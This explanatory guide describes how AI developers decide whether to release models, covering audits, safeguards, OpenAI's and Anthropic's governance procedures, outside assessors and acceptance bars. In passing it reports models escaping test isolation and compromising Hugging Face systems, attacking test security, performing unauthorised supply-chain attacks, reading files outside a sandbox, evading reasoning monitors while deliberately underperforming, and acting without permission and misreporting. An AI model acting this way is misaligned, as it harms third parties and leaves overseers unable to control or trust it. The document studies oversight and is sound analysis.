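# Deciding whether to release an AI model: security audits, deadlines and remaining risk

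## What is decided when an AI model is released

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are files of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model on large amounts of text and other data. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Releasing a model means letting people outside the team that built it use it. The release decision, or go/no-go, is whether to release the model as planned, release it with limits, or hold it back.

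Developers test a model before deciding whether to release it, because its useful skills can also cause harm. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Auditors are the people, inside or outside the company, who test a model or its protections and report the conclusions the results support. The decider is the person or body with authority to release the model and accept the remaining risk.

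### Kinds of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) places ways of releasing a model on a scale. At one end, the developer runs the model and users only send it requests. At the other, the developer publishes both the weights and the training data.

Most releases begin with internal use, when the company's own staff use the model before the public hears of it. This already carries risk, because a model that acts by itself can do something unwanted inside the company's network, and a thief can steal the weights before launch. For such reasons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among large AI developers, lists autonomous and deceptive abilities among those that may need attention during development. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company made internal use of GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026,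 conditional on an alignment evaluation. Alignment here means that the model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set.

In a limited release, the developer admits fewer users, admits only vetted ones, or turns some functions off. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and kept testing it during that preview. General access lets anyone who signs up use the model, either in an app or through a programming interface (API) that other companies use to build their products. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor how people use the model, quickly tighten a filter or shut the model down.

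A developer can release one set of weights in two of these ways at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic repeated the arrangement with version 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that an older Claude model answers when Fable 5.2 blocks a request in either field. A release decision therefore concerns a combination of weights, users and safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm from a model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring or restricted access. An auditor has to know which combination is being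 considered for release.

Unlike other forms of release, publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Once people have downloaded the file, they can copy, alter and share it, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also loses most safeguards. Filters that run on its servers have no effect on a copy that runs elsewhere, and a little further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove the model's refusals. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the corrected version protects only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues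 conclude that developers should set the test results that trigger concern more conservatively for open models than for closed ones.

They also describe the benefits of openness. Outsiders can inspect an open model properly, hospitals and firms can run it without sending private data elsewhere, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it to those languages. Running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced attackers.

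The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm the release adds, which depends on what people can already get. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025, and the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares it with other open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which performed about as well. Somebody looking for such help in an open model could therefore already find it. Judging releases this way can still mislead, because every release joins the baseline for the next one, and a run of small additions can amount to a large one.

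### What an audit can test

Whether a model is "safe to release" depends on the model, its safeguards, and the company's own systems. A good result on one gives little information about the others.

Auditors want to know what the model can do and what it tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum describes increasingly expensive methods for testing what it can do. Testers can compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. They can check for a particular skill whose absence has held attackers back, such as laboratory technique. Or they can simulate a long stretch of an attack, for instance by having novices work through a series of steps with and without the model's help. All of these methods depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, so a low score may mean only that they did not try hard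 enough. A model that refuses a question about viruses may still be able to answer it, so some developers keep a version with few refusals for these tests.

A model's tendency is what it does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which the company gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left open a way to cheat, which was to attack the security systems around the exercise. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Astra was more likely than two predecessors to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. Both results can be true because they come from different situations, and good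 behaviour in one may not carry over to another.

Safeguards need a different sort of test, run on the product as customers will receive it. A red team of testers tries to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would, mainly by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to do what it should refuse. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves roughly one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch, namely classifiers (smaller programs that screen the traffic) and monitoring of accounts after the fact.

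The company's systems must protect the model from thieves and contain it during tests. Containment failed in July 2026, when models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test got round their isolation controls, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* recounts the episode, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites it among the reasons for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to train offline, got through a network weakness and reached a public chatbot. Mint reported that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, and an auditor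 of containment would ask about both delays.

Weak security can also undermine good results on other safety tests, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without any filter and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

### From checkpoint to launch

During training, a developer saves successive versions of the model, called checkpoints. A later checkpoint may behave differently from the one the auditors tested. Some developers test a checkpoint close to the launch version and then use automatic measurements to confirm that the launch version behaves the same way, but the Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider these techniques reliable. So the audit proper starts when the auditors receive a checkpoint that is the launch version or very close to it.

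Astra's case shows the order of events and how work on a release decision can begin during development. By 10 August 2026, OpenAI's preliminary results meant it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Critical is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protections. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI paused any activity with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before launch, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

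In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included those flaws, so it built a new set of 20 recent ones. Astra did well on these too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In sessions with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying computer. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

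That conclusion determined what the safeguards had to achieve, not whether the model would be released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for such cases, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The recommendation draws on the auditors' findings, each of which is a weakness with a severity rating. For example, when an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it. Anthropic also uses outside testers' input in its launch decisions.

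The people deciding on release then compare the findings with an acceptance bar, which is set before testing and defines the result a model or safeguard must reach to be released. Established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before any analysis (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). OpenAI's bar for Astra was that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and on 1 September, after weeks of delay, the company judged that they did.

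The model launched to general users two days later. Its most advanced cybersecurity functions were to go first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests, safeguards and known problems. This one includes evaluations by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. Not every developer publishes a system card, and Ziosi and colleagues call adoption uneven.

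OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and that it could evade the monitors that read that reasoning when testers told it to underperform on purpose. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed with a stated residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so.

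### Where the date comes from

Companies seldom base a launch date on test results, though the results can change it. OpenAI had planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but dropped the plan after internal tests found that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The news came out on 28 September, a day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, around which Mint had expected some announcement about the model. Companies schedule such events months ahead, before anyone can know the test results.

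Competition also puts pressure on release dates. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, two days before Astra's launch. In November Anthropic released version 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on the 17th, about a week later. This timing does not prove that either company was responding to the other, though each had an obvious interest in not staying behind for long. Customers and finances add less visible pressure. A firm that builds a product on the next model plans its own launch around the promised date, and a developer that has paid for months of training earns nothing from the model until people can use it.

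### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer will release an agent model in 10 working days. The model carries out tasks by itself with software tools. Six auditors will work on it full time until then, for a total of 60 person-days. The developer expects users to run one million agent tasks a day after launch.

When a model handles a million tasks a day, even rare failures add up. If it does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000, that will happen about 100 times a day. At one in a million, it will still happen about once a day, or some 30 times in the first month.

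## Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

The six auditors in the invented example have 10 working days, and they will waste some of that time if nobody has decided who receives their findings and who may act on them. The chief executive makes the final decision on an ordinary release at OpenAI, and does so jointly with one other officer at Anthropic. Other people can advise or publish, and in a few cases they can overrule the decision.

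### OpenAI's procedure

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued on 15 April 2025, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each, the concern is "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI handles smaller harms by other means, so many of an auditor's findings will never go through the procedure described here.

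Every model within the framework's scope takes a set of automated tests before release. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a closer study, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also examines a report on the safeguards. It then has three options:

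- It can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and recommend release.
- It can ask for more testing of how well the safeguards work.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend different release conditions or additional or better safeguards.

The list does not include a flat "do not release". OpenAI also wants the group's further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A group that thought a model dangerous would therefore send the chief executive a set of conditions, though it could make them strict enough to amount to a delay.

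Under Appendix B of the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. In the framework's wording, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot hold up a release by withholding its view. This stops a slow or divided group from blocking a launch by default, but it also allows a launch to go ahead before the group has finished its work.

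OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them, with the stated aim of combining continuity with fresh perspectives. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A weakness of this arrangement is that members who want another term depend on the leadership they advise, and if the group is divided, a chair chosen by that same leadership may decide what it recommends.

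The group does have some power of its own. It approves the descriptions of how each severe harm could come about, and it decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. If it decides the framework doesn't apply, the model skips everything described above.

Only the board has express power to reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The framework does not require the board's approval before launch, so the board may reverse a decision after the model is already in use. A reversal at that point still helps if the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, but it does little once the weights are public.

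In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document on legal requirements in California and the European Union, but still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In Version 2 of the framework, OpenAI forecast that it would update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August, with Astra already under suspicion, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. Two weeks later it designated Astra as Critical, the first time it had given a model that designation.

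OpenAI's newer statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board committee. Version 2 is firmer because it makes the group responsible for reviewing every release within its scope. The looser wording may reflect the larger number of decisions the new process covers, many of them about research. It could also give staff discretion over what the group sees. Before testing starts, an auditor at OpenAI would want to know which reading applies.

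### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the company gave a second outlet the same denial. The Financial Times had not withdrawn the story when The Next Web added its update.

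The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams took over such subjects. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people organized this way still count as a team.

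The change leaves formal authority where it was, because Appendix B assigns no role to the Preparedness team, but it may affect the quality of the advice. According to The Next Web, the case for splitting up the work is that specialists sit next to the engineers who build the systems, whereas warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Somebody has to be responsible for risks that span several subjects, such as a model using its hacking skill to interfere with AI research. By OpenAI's account, that person would be Jain.

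### Anthropic's procedure

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It was the fifth version since 24 February, so anyone relying on a clause should check the date of the version they are using.

The procedure centres on a Risk Report, which covers Anthropic's models together and appears every three to six months. Internal specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for release and further development.

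After approving the report, the executives promptly send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Both bodies therefore learn of an ordinary decision after the executives have made it. The executives need explicit approval from both only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. A board can always instruct a chief executive, but this procedure does not require anyone to ask the directors or the trust for objections before an ordinary launch.

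Anthropic requires two people to approve, which is a check that OpenAI's framework lacks. How effective the check is depends on how willing the officer is to refuse, and the procedure has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

Risk Reports also come out less often than models. If Anthropic launches a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For smaller increases in capability, the policy relies on the officer's general duty to approve releases in light of existing risk assessments.

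Since version 3.2, which Anthropic (2026) dates to 29 April, the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. A review is compulsory if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but even then the reviews would come after the executives' approval.

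### Outside assessors

An outside auditor may know a great deal about a model but have little freedom to speak about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and let its testers read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published results.

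Advice alone can change what a company publishes. In the spring, METR reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text in the ways anticipated in an updated review, and promised to publish again if other changes affected its opinion.

The terms improved in the autumn, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

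Anthropic began with METR, giving six of the evaluator's employees company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR may publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks they are justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

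METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Evaluators in a middle tier see less but may also publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in a lower tier, which includes the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's consent to publish. Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison holds for access but not for power, because a bank inspector works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR can only tell people what it found.

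OpenAI followed on 16 November with four "embedded assessors", listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
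- Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies to models late in training.
- Goodfire is analysing models while they train. It will publish its discoveries, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and quoted Apollo's terms. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

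Several researchers complained that this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She pointed out that employees tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

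Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine may not be impartial, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its account of an earlier investigation is useful. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. More access would not have solved this problem without more time.

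Time also limits how much embedded assessors can affect a particular launch. Only about eleven weeks separated the launch of GPT-6 Astra from the system card for GPT-6.2. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Publication can involve a further delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publishing them. The request is reasonable, because an attacker could exploit a flaw published before it is fixed. But a report that appears after the next launch can influence only later ones. The assessors are therefore better placed to judge OpenAI's methods than to settle whether a particular model should be released on a given day.

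### The US government

Government officials have shown that they can stop a release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes how this happened. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

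OpenAI released GPT-5.6 between those two dates and, at the government's request, limited it at first to trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities before launch and told it which partners were taking part. OpenAI also said it hoped to open the models to everyone in the coming weeks.

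The government had formally only made a request, but the company had just watched the Commerce Department take a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to comply whatever officials said. Lawfare's term "de facto" licensing describes these events better than "voluntary" does. Developers should expect that a government request may delay a release by some weeks, and should decide beforehand who will answer it.

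The powers of everyone described so far differ considerably:

| Who | Block a release? | Delay it? | Publish findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | Can ask for more tests, but leadership may go ahead | No independent right |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the company |
| OpenAI's board | Yes, by reversing the decision | Yes | Not specified in the framework |
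| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the company |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Under the policy, only where marginal risk plays a major role | Same condition | The trust can request a public outside review |
| METR at Anthropic | No | No | Yes, with narrow removals |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | No | Yes, with removals and a waiting period |
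| US government | Did so in June 2026 through export controls | Yes, in practice by request | Not part of the arrangement |

### An auditor's veto or one accountable executive

None of the auditors in the table can stop a launch. The developers' own rules offer some grounds both for and against giving auditors that power.

The case for a veto starts from the decision-maker's incentives. At OpenAI, the person who decides whether to release a model is also responsible for the company's revenue, launch schedule and competitive position, and chooses the members of the group that gives safety advice. Publication puts pressure on that person, but often too late to protect anyone from the model in question, whereas a veto can stop the release before harm occurs. The argument is strongest for open weights because nobody can recall them once they are released.

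Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning. Its scaling policy states that the best long-run arrangement is probably for third parties to judge whether all relevant developers' safety arguments are adequate. But Anthropic declines to bind itself alone to the strict standards it recommends for the industry, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, and it is hard to test. If it is right, though, it counts against a veto at a single company and in favour of one that a regulator applies to every developer.

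Opponents of a veto for auditors can point out how little each auditor sees. Transluce, for example, is studying one family of tests at OpenAI. It would be odd to let it decide whether to release a model whose security and usefulness it has not examined, when the chief executive receives evidence on all of these. Auditors also have an incentive to refuse release, because the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to stop but will hardly notice the benefits of a model they held back. If they depend on the company for their next contract, they also have an incentive to approve it.

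Giving auditors a veto could also weaken the audit. As long as the company chooses its auditors, their power to block a release gives it a reason to choose lenient ones and limit their access. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers partly address this by excluding organisations with a financial interest in the company and advising against teams whose income comes entirely from work for AI developers. An executive can also treat an auditor's failure to object as permission to release, whereas naming one decision-maker makes it clear afterwards whose judgement it was.

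Under the present system, executives sometimes refuse to release a model. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although no auditor had the power to make it do so. These cases are weak evidence of how often executives should have refused but didn't, because companies have much more reason to announce that they held back a model than that they overrode a warning.

While auditing remains voluntary and the developer picks the auditor, a single accountable executive seems the better choice, provided the auditor can force a short delay. OpenAI already uses a similar kind of delay during training. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof of danger.

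A release could work the same way. A sufficiently serious finding would hold the launch for a fixed period, and the executive could end the hold early only by signing a statement that goes to the board before the model is released. This would prevent the executive from quietly ignoring the finding without giving the auditor the power to keep a model off the market. The company would have to settle the length of the hold and the kind of finding that triggers it before testing begins, or the executive and the auditor will argue about both just before the launch. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it makes sense to go further and require the board's approval in advance.

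In the invented example, the chief executive names the chief technology officer to make the release decision, and a deputy to make it if the officer is absent. The lead auditor may hold the release for two working days. If the auditors find a fault that causes serious harm in one in 10,000 tasks, a two-day hold prevents about 200 serious failures, provided the engineers can repair the fault in that time. If the alarm is false, the company launches two days late.

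## Setting the bar before the results arrive

A company should set the acceptance bar before testing, for the same reason it should set the terms of a hold in advance. Suppose auditors find that an agent model exceeded its instructions in 14 of 10,000 test tasks. If nobody has said how many would be too many, the product team can sincerely call 14 negligible and the auditors can just as sincerely call it alarming. If the launch is a few days away, the company is likely to settle the argument in favor of keeping the date. With a written acceptance bar, the two sides have that argument before either knows which result it will have to defend.

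Setting the bar early also stops people from choosing which evidence counts after they see the results. If an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing any single test by luck, and the company runs five independent tests and decides later which one counts, it will have at least one pass to point to about two times in three. This can happen without cheating, because people who want to launch can easily find reasons to trust the good result and doubt the others. According to Ziosi and colleagues, risk managers in established industries decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, how to measure it, and how to choose between options such as release, restriction and delay.

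### The parts of a bar

A usable bar specifies a harm, a way to measure it, a number, the confidence required, and what happens if the model fails to meet the bar. The hacking section of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR offers but does not recommend, includes most of these parts. The harm is a damaging cyberattack that a model carries out by itself at no more than the cost of human experts. The measure is a set of hacking challenges, and the number is a 50% success rate on those that would take a median expert eight hours. A developer that expects a model to reach this level must first secure the weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing the model, the developer must also check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking functions.

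METR's definition does not specify how sure the developer must be of the success rate, and a good result can be luck. A model that oversteps in one task in 1,000 on average would still meet a bar of "no failures in 1,000 tasks" 37% of the time. Requiring 95% confidence means setting the bar so that a model at the limit would pass at most one time in 20.

Some uncertainty remains no matter how many tasks auditors run. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include a safety margin to cover such improvements, tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out.

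### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds in each area it covers. A High model can "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological weapon without human intervention. The thresholds for AI research are more quantitative, and one sign of a Critical model is that it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

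A model that crosses a threshold can still launch, as Astra did. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before launch, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The actual bar for release is therefore whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Thresholds help with planning. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross one, without waiting for a formal finding. It also decides in advance which automated test scores indicate a possible crossing, and its staff must set a level of effectiveness for each safeguard. But the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence rather than relying on any single score, and the required levels are not in the published framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers for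 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They judged that none states a measurable bar for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Outsiders can therefore learn that a model is rated High, but not how effective its safeguards had to be.

### A strong argument

Anthropic has moved away from specifying in advance which tests or controls would be sufficient. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has asked for a "strong argument". If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic wants the developer to show that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the product or stealing the weights. If people rely heavily on a model that might be capable of sabotage, the developer must argue that the model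 will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

These are part of the industry-wide standards that Anthropic declines to follow alone, not conditions for releasing its own models. For those models, it plans to keep at least its current protections against weapons misuse, and it expects to meet the recommended standard in that area. Its Risk Reports must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

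In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests and began to require a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The problem later appeared in biology, where Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

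This counts against any bar that rests on one test. An argument can at least weigh several kinds of evidence together. Engineers in other fields write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the method was developed around mature technologies and cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The bigger problem for a release decision is that nobody can tell beforehand which result would make the argument fail. A developer could largely fix this by writing down, before testing, which results would defeat its argument.

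### Numerical risk limits

Some industries limit the risk itself. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The usual rule for risks in between is to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. Ziosi and colleagues describe this rule and cite the aviation and nuclear limits.

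Limits of this kind combine how bad a harm is with how likely it is. Stelling and colleagues found no AI developer that states its risk tolerance this way. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not say what probability of that harm it would accept. xAI also names a level of harm, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

Developers have good reasons for stopping there. Aircraft makers calculate the one-in-a-billion figure from the measured failure rates of parts and backups, because establishing it by flying, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. An AI model has no comparable parts, and the chance that someone misuses it depends partly on who the attackers are and what other tools they have. Developers also have no relevant history from which to estimate the chance of loss of control, meaning that people can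 no longer direct a model or shut it down. A single figure can also hide this uncertainty by looking more precise than it is. But vagueness suits developers too, because outsiders can see when a company relaxes a published number.

The case against numerical bars is much weaker for failures common enough to count. An auditor can run an agent through thousands of tasks and record how often it oversteps its limits, so a numerical bar makes sense for that failure even if nobody can calculate the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

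### Marginal risk clauses

Whichever form a bar takes, a developer has to decide whether competitors' behaviour may change it. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
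- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic relies more on procedure. If it considers the risk from models across the industry high, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with those of competitors. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. The officer interprets the policy, and so would presumably decide whether the role is major and the board and the trust must be involved.

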